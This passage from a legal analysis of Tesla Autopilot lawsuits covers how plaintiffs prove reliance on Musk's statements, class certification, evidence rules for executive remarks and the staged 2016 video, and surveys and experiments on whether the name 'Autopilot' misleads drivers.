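Judge Chhabria was fairly generous to the family on whether a driver could reasonably rely on the other statements. Several dated from 2016, and Mendoza's car was a 2014 model. The judge reasoned that they could still have misled Mendoza because Tesla updates its cars' software over the air, so an owner might think a new claim applied to an old car. Musk's predictions could count too. Courts do not normally treat a forecast as fraud, but they make an exception when the speaker presents himself as specially qualified and the listener may reasonably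 rely on his superior knowledge. A carmaker's chief executive who repeatedly told investors and the press that his cars would soon drive themselves could fit that description.

The family also hoped to avoid having to show which individual statements the driver had seen. They had some support from *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), in which smokers sued cigarette companies under California's Unfair Competition Law over decades of advertising and public statements. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff exposed to a long-term advertising campaign did not have to identify the particular advertisements that had deceived him. It would have been unrealistic to expect a smoker to remember them. As Judge Chhabria described the rule, plaintiffs generally need only identify the false message at the core of the campaign.

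Judge Chhabria was not convinced that Tesla's statements had a common core. He compared Musk's 2016 statement that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver with his 2020 statement that Tesla's statistics showed it was safer to drive with Autopilot than without it. If Tesla knew all along that Autopilot was much less effective than it claimed, the 2016 statement would be false, but the 2020 statement might still be true, since a mediocre system and an attentive human could together do better than the human alone.

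His other, more persuasive reason was that the technology had changed quickly over those six years, so whether a statement was misleading depended on when Musk or Tesla made it. The family might have answered his point about the message by describing the core message more broadly, as a claim that drivers could trust Autopilot to drive. But the same sentence about Autopilot could have been false one year and closer to the truth a few updates later, whereas cigarettes were about as dangerous at the end of the tobacco campaign as at the beginning. A jury deciding whether Tesla lied would have to look at each statement and its date.

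The ruling is still hard on families. Few people could say which interview or headline gave them their opinion of a product, and a driver who has died cannot be asked. His relatives would need evidence such as a message in which he repeated a claim, a record of videos he had watched, or a passenger who remembered him talking about the car, as Mendoza's brother Caleb might have.

Tesla settled less than two months before the October 26, 2026 trial date, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reported that the ruling had set up a trial in which years of Musk's promises would become evidence. To prove fraud, though, the plaintiffs would have had to connect each promise to Mendoza. It was also uncertain whether believing the promises had made him inattentive. Autopilot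 had been on for about 12 minutes, and according to Carscoops the vehicle data reportedly indicated that he had generally kept contact with the steering wheel. A jury could have concluded that he was following instructions and therefore did not think the car was driving itself, or that he held the wheel because the car required it while trusting Autopilot to deal with the road.

### When the person misled is not the person hurt

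In August 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot ran into the back of a Ford on a California freeway. Benjamin Maldonado was driving the Ford, with his 15-year-old son Jovani beside him. The Ford rolled over and Jovani died. His family sued Tesla and the Tesla's driver. Tesla argued that even if it had misrepresented Autopilot to others, it had not misrepresented it to the family.

On March 27, 2025, Judge Rebekah Evenson of Alameda County Superior Court refused to end the fraud claim. Field (2025), in *Tesla Faces Fraud Claims Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, reported that the claims for fraudulent misrepresentation and punitive damages could go ahead because the family had filed them in time. The family's law firm, Singleton Schreiber, gives a fuller account of the judge's reasoning in *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, though it had an obvious interest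 in presenting the ruling as a landmark. According to the firm, Judge Evenson found "a triable issue of material fact" as to whether the Tesla's driver had relied on false claims by Tesla and Musk, and recognised that Tesla could be liable to crash victims whom its marketing had not directly misled.

That second point fits an established rule. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. It doesn't bind any court, but many courts adopt its rules. Sections 310 and 311 deal with false statements that lead to physical harm:

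- Section 310 covers conscious falsehoods. The speaker is liable for physical harm that results when someone acts on the statement, even if the injured person is somebody else. The speaker must have known that the statement was false, or that he lacked the knowledge he claimed to have. He must also have intended the statement to bring about an act that created an unreasonable risk of physical harm, or been in a position to realise that it probably would.
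- Section 311 covers careless falsehoods. A person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm when someone reasonably relies on it. This includes harm to third persons whom the speaker should have expected that reliance to put in danger.

Suppose a mechanic knows that a customer's brakes are failing but tells him they are fine. The customer cannot stop at a crossing and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian has never heard of the mechanic, but she can sue him under section 310 because the customer believed the lie and she was hurt as a result. If the mechanic had said the brakes were fine without checking them properly, section 311 would apply instead.

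The California Supreme Court relied on both sections in *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), the case about the school administrator's references. The court limited this wider duty to cases of physical injury. That makes little difference to a family like the Maldonados, but it means that a buyer who has only lost money cannot use the rule.

The rule changes whose reliance the plaintiffs must prove, but they must still prove that someone relied on the marketing. If the Key Largo crash had happened in California, Benavides Leon's family might have got past the objection that she had never relied on Tesla. They would then have had to prove that McGee had, but he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase and could not say for certain which videos he had watched. The Maldonado family seem to have had stronger evidence about the driver in their case, since the judge thought a jury could find that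 he had relied on Tesla's claims. But they were suing him too, which gave him a reason to say that Tesla had misled him, as Tesla's lawyers would no doubt have told the jury.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Tesla settled confidentially in September 2025, about a month before the trial was due to start, so no jury heard the evidence. Judge Evenson's ruling does not bind other judges, and no appeal court reviewed it. In Florida, Judge Bloom ruled the other way on careless statements, requiring that the victims themselves had relied on them. Her ruling did not settle whether a Florida bystander could sue over a deliberate lie.

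### Buyers who sue as a group

Reliance is also an issue for car buyers who say that Tesla overcharged them. A family can gather evidence about one driver, but thousands of buyers cannot each testify. They can sue as a class only if the same evidence can prove the main points for nearly all of them. *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, the California owners' case, shows how far a court might go in presuming that people saw a company's marketing.

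The lead plaintiff, Thomas LoSavio, paid Tesla $8,000 in 2017 for two software packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. He said he had relied on a claim that the car already had all the hardware it needed for full self-driving. He had also read that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. In the *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let buyers sue together and treated the hardware claim and the cross-country claim very differently.

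The hardware claim was on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024. It also appeared at times on the pages for the Model S and Model X, in a blog post and in a newsletter. Courts presume that shoppers have seen a product's label, even though some throw the box away without reading it. Judge Lin thought Tesla's website worked in much the same way, because Tesla sold directly to its customers.

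Tesla tried to rebut this with traffic figures from December 2019, when more than 11 million people visited its website but only about 14,000 visited the Autopilot page. Judge Lin answered that most visitors had not come to buy FSD, so the figures revealed little about the people who had. The data also left out the Model S and Model X pages. The criticism is fair, but the figures did not prove the buyers' case either, because nobody had counted how many buyers read the page.

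By contrast, Judge Lin would not infer that almost every buyer had seen Musk's promise of a drive across the country. He had made it once at a news conference and three times on Twitter, and it had never appeared on Tesla's website. He had more than 200 million followers, but one of the posts drew only about 300 engagements (replies, likes and so on) and another about 2,000. The judge found that occasional posts by a famous person were not enough to support the inference without evidence of how many people they had reached.

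Once Judge Lin had accepted that buyers saw the hardware claim, she did not need proof that each of them had believed it. California law lets a court infer reliance when a company makes the same important misstatement to a whole group. A misstatement is important if a reasonable person would care about it when deciding whether to buy. Judge Lin thought anyone paying for FSD would care whether the car could ever drive itself. She left out people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because Tesla did not market that package as full self-driving.

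Tesla got permission to appeal her order before trial, and the case went on hold in January 2026 (Mealey's, *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported Tesla, arguing that a class must not contain large numbers of people who never saw the misleading statements. LoSavio replied that the evidence supported an inference that the class had seen them (Mealey's, *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims*, 2026). On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out the order (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The judges found no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False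 Ad Classes*). The owners have since asked the full court to reconsider and to clarify the standard (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

The decision is about group lawsuits, so it does not stop a bereaved family from proving what one driver saw. It may have little effect on such a family, because a single plaintiff only has to show that one driver probably read the page, while a class fails if many of its members never did. But before October 2026, a family could have cited Judge Lin's reasoning to argue that anyone who paid for FSD must have read Tesla's description of it. That argument is weaker now, and a family would do better to find a browsing history or an email.

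### Claims that do not depend on what the driver saw

The consumer-expectations test avoids most of this problem because jurors consider what a typical consumer would expect, not what one driver believed. In the Key Largo case, it did not matter whether McGee got the idea that his car would stop for a parked vehicle from a video, a neighbour or three months of driving. The plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that ordinary consumers would have expected the same.

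Other ways around the problem require more evidence about the driver. A bystander using the Restatement rule must prove that he relied on the company's statement. The rule from the tobacco case lets a family avoid naming a particular advertisement, but only if the whole campaign had one message, which is hard to show for software that keeps changing. A failure-to-warn claim raises a similar question about whether the driver would have heeded a better warning.

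Even a design claim needs evidence that the driver's trust in the car contributed to the crash. Cummings's concession that McGee might have picked up his phone anyway weakened the design claim as much as it would have weakened a fraud claim. But the plaintiffs could still rely on criticisms that did not depend on his state of mind, such as the car's failure to warn him about an obstacle it had detected.

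Tesla objects that if the test is about ordinary consumers, the plaintiffs must connect the marketing to them, and they never showed that ordinary buyers relied on what Musk said. A remark that hardly anyone heard cannot have shaped what the public expects. The buyers' lawsuit partly supports this objection. Even Judge Lin, who certified a class, would not assume that buyers had seen Musk's posts about driving across the country, and the Ninth Circuit would not accept even Tesla's own website as proof for the whole class.

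The plaintiffs can reasonably answer that a class action has to account for nearly every buyer, whereas the consumer-expectations test asks jurors to judge what a typical buyer expects, which they can do without counting how many buyers saw a statement. Newspapers and television also repeat Musk's remarks to people who have never read his posts. But neither point shows that a particular remark reached enough people to matter. The name "Autopilot" and the descriptions on Tesla's website are safer evidence of ordinary expectations than something Musk said once in a press call, and his remarks are more useful when they repeat what Tesla was already telling its customers.

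The objection has not succeeded so far. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla used its post-trial motion to complain about Musk's statements, but Judge Bloom found that it offered no new arguments that would justify overturning the verdict.

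## Which executive statements and videos can a jury see?

Elon Musk has talked publicly about Autopilot since at least 2015, and Tesla has published videos and safety figures. The judge decides which of these the jury sees, based partly on the type of claim. A design claim depends on what ordinary consumers expected, while a fraud claim depends on what one person relied on, so a judge might admit a video in a design case but exclude it from a fraud case over the same crash.

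### What each kind of statement can prove

Claims about what the software could already do are the most useful to plaintiffs, because a jury can compare them with the car at the time. In 2016 Musk called Autopilot "probably better" than a human driver and said he would consider autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated both in his order as statements about the present that could support a fraud claim. The family of Wei Lun Huang, the driver who died while playing a game on his phone, cited a blunter remark from the same year, in which Musk allegedly said that a Model S or Model X could already "drive autonomously with greater safety than a person", according to The Star's *Elon, or deepfake?* (2023).

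Broad praise like this is weak evidence about any particular crash. A driver could believe that Autopilot was better than a person and still not know whether it would stop for an SUV parked beyond an intersection.

Musk was sometimes much more specific. In her summary-judgment order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Judge Bloom quoted his September 2016 explanation of how Tesla had improved Autopilot's braking. He said the radar did not need to recognise an object, only to detect something dense that the car was going to hit, such as a pile of junk metal, an alien spaceship or "a truck crossing the road". He thought that with Autosteer on, the car would most likely brake to a complete stop rather than hit the object at a lower speed.

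This is probably the plaintiffs' best statement for the Key Largo crash, where the car hit a large metal object side-on. In its post-trial motion, Tesla said Musk had never suggested that its 2019 cars would stop for objects outside their lane, but his remark about the crossing truck seems to contradict that. However, he had hedged his description, and he wasn't talking about a driver who was pressing the accelerator.

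Some accurate claims about the present could still mislead. Around October 2015, Musk said that the car's camera could read "pretty much any sign". McGee's car detected the stop sign at Key Largo but wasn't designed to stop for it.

Predictions are harder for plaintiffs to use. In a 2017 TED talk, Musk said that in about two years Tesla owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove themselves. That prediction cannot prove what a 2019 Model S could do, and nobody disputed that McGee's car lacked the hardware needed to become self-driving later. The talk is better evidence of what buyers expected. The two years were nearly up when McGee crashed, so a buyer who remembered the talk might have assumed that Tesla was close to delivering. The talk could also help to prove fraud, but only with evidence that Musk didn't believe his timetable.

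Some remarks combine claims about the present with predictions. According to Judge Bloom's order, Musk claimed two days before the Key Largo crash that Autopilot was so advanced that it did not require driver monitoring. The full quotation is more qualified. Musk expected the car to keep checking for hands on the wheel "for at least six months", but he said he would be shocked if, by the following year at the latest, human intervention did not make driving less safe. He compared a human driver to an elevator operator, whom nobody would now trust with the lever.

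Jurors who heard only the comparison could conclude that Musk thought monitoring was already pointless, without learning from the rest of his answer that Tesla still required it. Under the federal rule of completeness, when one side plays part of a statement, the other can insist that jurors hear the rest at the same time if fairness requires it.

Safety statistics prove less than they seem to. Musk claimed that about half a million people would have been saved if every car had Autopilot, and the safety report on Tesla's website compared cars using it favourably with cars without it. These figures can make the danger of relying on Autopilot less obvious, but they do not show that the software drives better than a person, because a person was in the driver's seat. Drivers also tend to use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on other roads. To prove the figures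 misleading, a plaintiff would need an expert to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the road.

### How Tesla made the 2016 video

Tesla released its best-known promotional video in October 2016. Fortune (2023) describes a Tesla driving for nearly four minutes through side streets, along a highway and into a parking lot. The man in the driver's seat never touches the wheel. An opening message told viewers that he was only there for legal reasons and that the car was "driving itself". Musk promoted the video on Twitter with the words "no human input at all". It was still archived on Tesla's website in January 2023, according to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, so people shopping for a Tesla in 2019 could have found it.

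In July 2022, the Huang family's lawyers questioned Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Autopilot software, under oath, and he explained how Tesla had made its 2016 video promoting self-driving. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023) reported that no Tesla employee had previously confirmed these details. The video showed a Model X stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one, which the system in customers' cars could not do. Elluswamy said his team set out, at Musk's request, to record a demonstration of the system's capabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Engineer testifies Tesla faked video of Model X driving itself in 2016* (2023).

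By the time of the Benavides case, nobody disputed that Tesla had staged parts of the video or that one of its cars had crashed during production.

Elluswamy also gave Tesla's defence, that the intent was "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" but to show what was possible (quoted in Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged*, 2023). That may be true, but viewers could not tell this from the video's opening message, which was in the present tense.

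How the video was made is strong evidence in a fraud claim, because the people who staged the scenes must have known that customers' cars could not do the same. It matters much less in a design claim, where Tesla is liable whether or not it meant to mislead anyone. Consumers formed their expectations from the finished video, so a crash that Tesla left out of it cannot have affected those expectations. A judge could reasonably let jurors see the video but exclude evidence of the crash, because that evidence would mainly make Tesla look dishonest.

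The video also matches the facts of the Key Largo crash less closely than the radar remark does. It could lead an ordinary consumer to expect a Tesla to stop at an intersection, but McGee knew that his car would not stop for signs or traffic lights.

### Hearsay and authentication

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally keep it from juries because nobody can cross-examine the speaker.

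The hearsay rule rarely keeps out a carmaker's own publicity. Federal rules don't count an opposing party's statement as hearsay when it is used against that party, and California law reaches much the same result through an exception. This covers what a chief executive says about his company's cars as part of his job. In any case, the plaintiffs usually aren't offering Musk's claims as true. They think Autopilot was worse than a human driver, and they want jurors to consider the effect of telling people it was better.

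Tesla cannot use the same rule to offer Musk's more cautious remarks as proof of what they assert, because the rule only lets a party use its opponent's words. Tesla can still offer the remarks to show what the public had heard. For example, Tesla said in its post-trial motion that Musk had warned Autopilot did not account for traffic lights or stop signs.

News reports are harder to admit as evidence, because an article that quotes Musk is the reporter's out-of-court statement that he said those words. Lawyers therefore prefer a recording or the original post. Before the Benavides trial, Tesla asked Judge Bloom to exclude all media reports, outside statements and videos about how Autopilot worked or failed to work. She thought the request was too broad to decide in advance and left Tesla to object to particular items at trial.

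Whoever offers a recording must also authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. Someone who attended the interview can do this, and so can the broadcaster. Authentication is easier still if the company agrees that the recording is genuine, as the Huang family asked Tesla to do.

### Could the recordings of Musk be fakes?

In their lawsuit against Tesla in Santa Clara County, California, the Huang family asked the company to admit that recordings of Musk from nearly ten years of speeches and interviews were authentic. Tesla replied that it could neither admit nor deny their authenticity. In February 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker ordered Tesla to make further inquiries. She did not yet allow the family's lawyers to depose Musk, but suggested that she might if Tesla failed to consult him.

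In a court filing that April, Tesla (2023) said it had sent Musk the recordings and the wording of the statements, but he had no recordings or notes of his own and could not remember the details. Tesla therefore gave the same answer as before. It argued that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated videos or audio recordings. One showed him giving a TED talk about cryptocurrency that never took place. Tesla said that if someone could fake an entire interview, they could also change a few words in a real one.

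Tesla's better argument was that the family had not shown that they had tried to get the original recordings or find witnesses to the interviews. Yet the family had found and questioned a Tesla owner who had posted a YouTube video of himself trying to replicate the crash. Tesla also said that some of the family's requests misquoted Musk or left out important context.

The family wanted more than an admission, and asked Judge Pennypacker to penalise Tesla for its answers by ruling that the consumer-expectations test applied to the case and that Autopilot's design failed it. That ruling would have decided the central question in the family's favour because of a dispute over recordings, and Tesla reasonably objected that it would violate due process.

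They also asked to question Musk, and Judge Pennypacker tentatively ordered a deposition of up to three hours, in which the lawyers could ask him whether he had made the statements. California courts generally protect top executives from depositions when the other side can get the information in a less intrusive way, but few people would know better than Musk whether he had made them. According to The Star, California judges almost always finalise such tentative rulings with few major changes.

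Judge Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling" and warned that famous people could say whatever they liked and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Michigan Public (2023) connected the dispute with the "liar's dividend", a term the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used in a 2018 paper for the advantage that dishonest people gain when the public learns how easy it is to fake a recording.

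The judge was right to be sceptical. Tesla had shown that fakes of Musk existed, but not that there was anything suspicious about these recordings. It told the family that it did not expect anyone to have altered the files, and conceded that they could use that statement as evidence of authenticity. A recording from 2016 is especially unlikely to be a deepfake, because the techniques were then at an early stage. If the family could show that the recording had been online since that year, there would be little doubt that it was authentic.

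The case settled shortly before trial, so no jury heard the recordings. Judge Pennypacker's ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives executives a reason to be careful, because those who cannot remember what they said may have to say so under oath.

### Judge Bloom's line at the Key Largo trial

Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Before the Benavides trial, Tesla argued that Musk's statements were irrelevant because they concerned fully self-driving cars, which McGee did not own.

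Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's argument on June 30, 2025, four days after her summary-judgment order. She held that Musk's statements would help jurors decide whether an ordinary consumer would have expected Autopilot to warn of the collision or avoid it. She found that Musk seemed to be discussing Autopilot generally, and that Tesla had not shown he was describing only future vehicles. She also noted that Tesla was regularly updating the system, so a remark about future software could affect what people expected of a car they already owned.

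She did not rule all forward-looking statements inadmissible. Tesla could object at trial to any remark that was clearly a prediction or an aspiration, or that clearly applied only to fully self-driving cars.

Judge Bloom admitted the promotional videos for the same reason, whether or not McGee had seen them. Tesla argued that the "Paint It, Black" video showed what it hoped to build, citing the blog post that accompanied it. Bloom answered that this was not apparent from the video itself and that ordinary consumers could have watched it without reading the post. This seems right, particularly because Musk promoted the video on Twitter with a claim that the car drove itself.

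Judge Bloom was stricter about Musk's private conduct. The plaintiffs wanted Robert Sumwalt, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, to testify that Musk had once hung up on him. She excluded the testimony because nobody had offered evidence of why Musk ended the call, so jurors would have had to guess that he disdained safety regulators. A private phone call also could not have influenced what consumers expected.

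A California judge might also exclude some of Musk's public remarks. In the Huang case, Tesla argued that the remarks were irrelevant to the consumer-expectations test. California ties that test to everyday experience, which Tesla said left no room for public statements, however prominent the speaker. The Florida Supreme Court's *Aubin* decision supports the opposite view, since it connects the test to the image a manufacturer creates. A California plaintiff could reply that advertising is part of people's everyday experience of a car, but Judge Pennypacker had not decided the question.

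A federal judge may exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it could lead jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as disliking Musk, and not simply because it hurts the other side's case. Before trial, Judge Bloom found that Tesla had not shown undue prejudice.

After the verdict, Tesla argued that events had proved the judge wrong. It said she had ruled clearly forward-looking statements inadmissible, but the plaintiffs "blew past this limit again and again" by introducing remarks about complete autonomy. It warned that using such remarks in product-liability cases would discourage companies from predicting technological breakthroughs.

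Tesla overstated the ruling, since Judge Bloom had only left it free to object. In this part of its motion, Tesla also did not identify any particular prediction that the jury should not have heard, which makes the complaint difficult to assess. A party that loses a definite ruling before trial doesn't have to repeat its objection to preserve it for appeal. But Judge Bloom had postponed any decision on clearly forward-looking remarks, so Tesla would need to show that it objected when the plaintiffs offered them.

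Tesla's complaint about the closing argument is stronger. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' lawyers described a company-wide campaign of misinformation and asked jurors to give the company a wake-up call. Judge Bloom had already ruled that jurors could not use Musk's remarks to find the culpability required for punitive damages. They could still consider the remarks when deciding what consumers expected, and it is hard to be sure that they kept the two questions separate. Judges usually deal with this risk by telling the jury what it may use the evidence for.

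To get a new trial, Tesla had to persuade Judge Bloom that the remarks were inadmissible and had probably influenced the verdict substantially, but it failed to do so.

### Puffery and predictions

Carmakers often describe an executive's remark as puffery or as a forward-looking statement, but neither label automatically keeps it from a jury. Both are mainly defences to claims, such as fraud, in which the remark itself is the wrong. In a design claim against Tesla, the plaintiffs use Musk's remarks as evidence of what he led people to expect, not as the basis for liability. A vague boast may be admissible for that purpose, though it is weak evidence.

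The more specific and measurable a claim is, the less likely it is to be puffery. Musk's remark that radar gave the car "superhuman sensors" is plausibly puffery. His statement that the car would most likely stop completely for a truck crossing the road is not, because an engineer could test it. "Probably better" than a human driver falls in between. "Better" is vague and "probably" is a hedge, but people can compare crash rates, and a carmaker has data that its customers lack. Judge Chhabria let that remark go forward, along with "basically a solved problem", which seems closer to puffery.

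Judge Chhabria also let the Mendoza family base claims on Musk's predictions because of his special knowledge, but he was ruling on their allegations, before either side had presented evidence. The family would still have had to prove that Musk didn't believe the predictions or had no basis for them, and that Genesis Mendoza had relied on them.

### Why Tesla won against its investors

Investors also sued, alleging that Musk and Tesla had misled them between 2019 and 2023 about how safe and capable the self-driving technology was and how quickly it was developing. Hawkins (2024) reported that Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin dismissed the case because the investors had not shown that Musk acted with "deliberate recklessness". She considered many of his claims corporate puffery and others forward-looking statements.

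The investors appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on December 2, 2025, in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The three judges did not discuss puffery. They held that the investors had failed to allege either that the statements were false when made or that Musk and Tesla had the necessary fraudulent intent.

The judges sorted the statements into three groups:

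- Safety. Tesla had told people that its technology required a fully attentive driver. Read fairly, the judges thought, Musk had claimed only that a driver with the technology was safer than a driver without it.
- Capability. Musk had called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges did not take this to mean that it already drove without human help, because he had also said that he still had to intervene.
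- Timing. At least four of the eight predictions were clearly opinions, and the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk didn't believe them. Tesla's letters to California regulators did not help, because Tesla had never told the regulators that his timetable was impossible.

The Ninth Circuit's view on safety was close to Judge Chhabria's. He had also recognised that a claim about people driving with Autopilot could be true even if the software was mediocre by itself.

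The courts reached different results on predictions mainly because investors must meet a much higher standard at the start of a case. In an ordinary fraud case in federal court, a complaint must identify the false statement in detail but can allege in general terms that the speaker knew it was false. In securities cases, a 1995 federal law requires specific facts that create a strong inference of fraudulent intent. Judges must also consider innocent explanations, and the inference of fraud must be at least as convincing as any of them.

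The investors' facts did not meet this standard. Musk had said he was deeply involved in engineering the technology, but the investors could not link that role to any specific information that contradicted his statements. He had sold a large share of his stock, but possibly for the innocent reason that he needed money to buy Twitter. Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that development might take longer than planned, which weakened the case for deliberate recklessness. Those warnings may matter less in claims by car buyers, few of whom read a company's disclosures to investors.

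The 1995 law also protects many predictions in securities cases, particularly when they come with meaningful warnings. A carmaker cannot use it as a defense in a lawsuit over a crash.

The judges treated Musk's expertise differently but did not contradict each other, because they were deciding different questions. Judge Chhabria asked whether a consumer could reasonably trust Musk's predictions, and Musk's position at Tesla made that more likely. The Ninth Circuit asked what Musk knew, which his position alone could not prove. If the Mendoza case had reached trial, the family would also have needed more than his position to prove what he knew.

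The Ninth Circuit denied the investors' petition for a rehearing in January 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). The decision is unpublished, so it generally does not bind other judges. Carmakers can still cite it to argue that jurors should read a boast together with the company's reminders to pay attention.

A family could reply that the investors' case covered a different period. The Ninth Circuit wrote that Musk had not claimed Tesla's technology could drive itself more safely than a human. But the Huang family cited a remark from 2016, three years before the period the investors sued over, that appears to make that claim.

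## How can plaintiffs prove that a name misleads drivers, and that the company knew?

Plaintiffs who rely on the name "Autopilot" must persuade jurors that it misleads ordinary people, and surveys and experiments can help show this. In a fraud claim, they must also prove that Tesla knew the name was misleading or was reckless about it. This requires evidence of the information Tesla had before the crash, such as objections to the name, data from its own cars and reports of earlier crashes.

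### What drivers thought the names meant

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, ran the best-known survey in 2018. It telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked about the names of five Level 2 systems then on sale: Tesla's Autopilot, Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, and said whether particular activities would be safe while each system was running. The interviewers did not mention the brands or explain what the systems did.

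Of the drivers asked about Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Six percent thought they could safely take a nap, compared with 3 percent for the others. More people also thought it was safe to read, text or talk on a cellphone with Autopilot. Teoh (2020) reported in *What's in a name?* that drivers were most likely to consider every activity in the survey safe with Autopilot, and that the other four names differed less from one another.

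About 800 drivers answered for each name, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the word alone caused the gap, because Autopilot was already famous. Some drivers must have recognised it as Tesla's and answered based on what they had heard in the news.

Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, yet no more than a third of drivers thought it safe to let go of the wheel while using it. People were guessing from the names, and some guessed too cautiously. A carmaker could argue that this makes the survey a poor measure of what buyers believe once they know the car, while plaintiffs could argue that it shows how little the public knows about these systems apart from their names.

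Tesla could also point out that 52 percent of drivers did not call hands-off driving with Autopilot safe. The consumer-expectations test sets no percentage, so jurors would have to decide what that figure shows about the ordinary consumer's expectations. Courts have accepted shares much smaller than the other 48 percent in false-advertising lawsuits between competitors. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a federal appeals court thought it enough that about 15 percent of people in a survey had misunderstood the name of a heartburn medicine. But the question there was whether the name deceived a substantial part of the audience, which is easier to prove than what a typical consumer expects.

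*What's In A Name?* (2018), published by the motoring organisation AAA five months before the Key Largo crash, reported that 40 percent of Americans expected partially automated systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The date helps plaintiffs because Tesla could have read the results while McGee was still shopping for a car. However, AAA grouped the names together, so its figure cannot show that Autopilot misled people more than the other names did.

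### One system under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports an on-road experiment, whereas surveys record what people say they would do. The researchers recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., none of whom had driven a car with a Level 2 system. They used a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise and covered its logos. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety funded the experiment.

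Half the drivers learned to use a system under the name "AutonoDrive", and the other half learned to use the same system under the name "DriveAssist". A third of each group read a booklet, a third watched a video, and a third rode along for a demonstration. Both groups received all the important safety information and no false statements, but the emphasis differed. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, while the DriveAssist booklet showed hands resting near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator sounded energetic until he reached the system's limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice.

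Everyone then filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them, and filled in a second questionnaire. Near the halfway point, the system handed control back to the driver without advance notice.

| Result | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Knew, after driving, that the system did not respond to vehicles at its sides | 44% | 84% |
| Knew, after driving, that it did not respond to vehicles behind | 69% | 89% |
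| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than five seconds to take back control | 23% | 6% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |

The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat, speed or hold a phone conversation while using the system. Before the drive, they were more confident than the DriveAssist group that it would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described.

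Some of these results are weaker than they look. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so doing so was a sign of confidence, not misuse. The difference in slow reactions was not statistically significant with the four-second cutoff the researchers had chosen in advance. The most serious problem for a plaintiff is that the experiment changed the name along with the pictures, tone and demonstrations, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the name. It is therefore better evidence about a whole marketing campaign than about the word "Autopilot".

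The experiment is very good evidence that drivers can know they must pay attention and still overestimate what the car will do for them. All but two of the 90 drivers knew that they had to keep paying attention, whichever name they had heard, but many of them still overestimated the car. McGee described the same combination of beliefs when he said that he was responsible for driving but expected the car not to hit a parked vehicle. Tesla treats his belief that he was responsible as proof that nothing misled him.

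Both studies describe what the public thought in 2018 and 2019. That suits a trial about a 2019 crash, but a family suing over a 2026 crash would need newer evidence, because people have since seen years of news about Tesla. Ipsos (2025), published by the UK government, is more recent and covers more names. It examined what people understood by Autopilot, Co-pilot and Full Self-Driving, including what they thought each could do and who they thought was legally responsible while a feature was switched on. British drivers may not think like Floridians, so a plaintiff's expert would probably use such a study as a model for an American one.

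### How an expert would present the studies

An expert witness has to explain a survey to jurors, and a judge is more likely to find its methods reliable if other researchers have reviewed the work. Teoh's survey appeared in the *Journal of Safety Research*, and Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024) published the AAA Foundation experiment in an academic journal as *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*. Under the federal rules, an expert can read passages from a reliable publication to the jury, but the jurors do not take the article with them when they deliberate.

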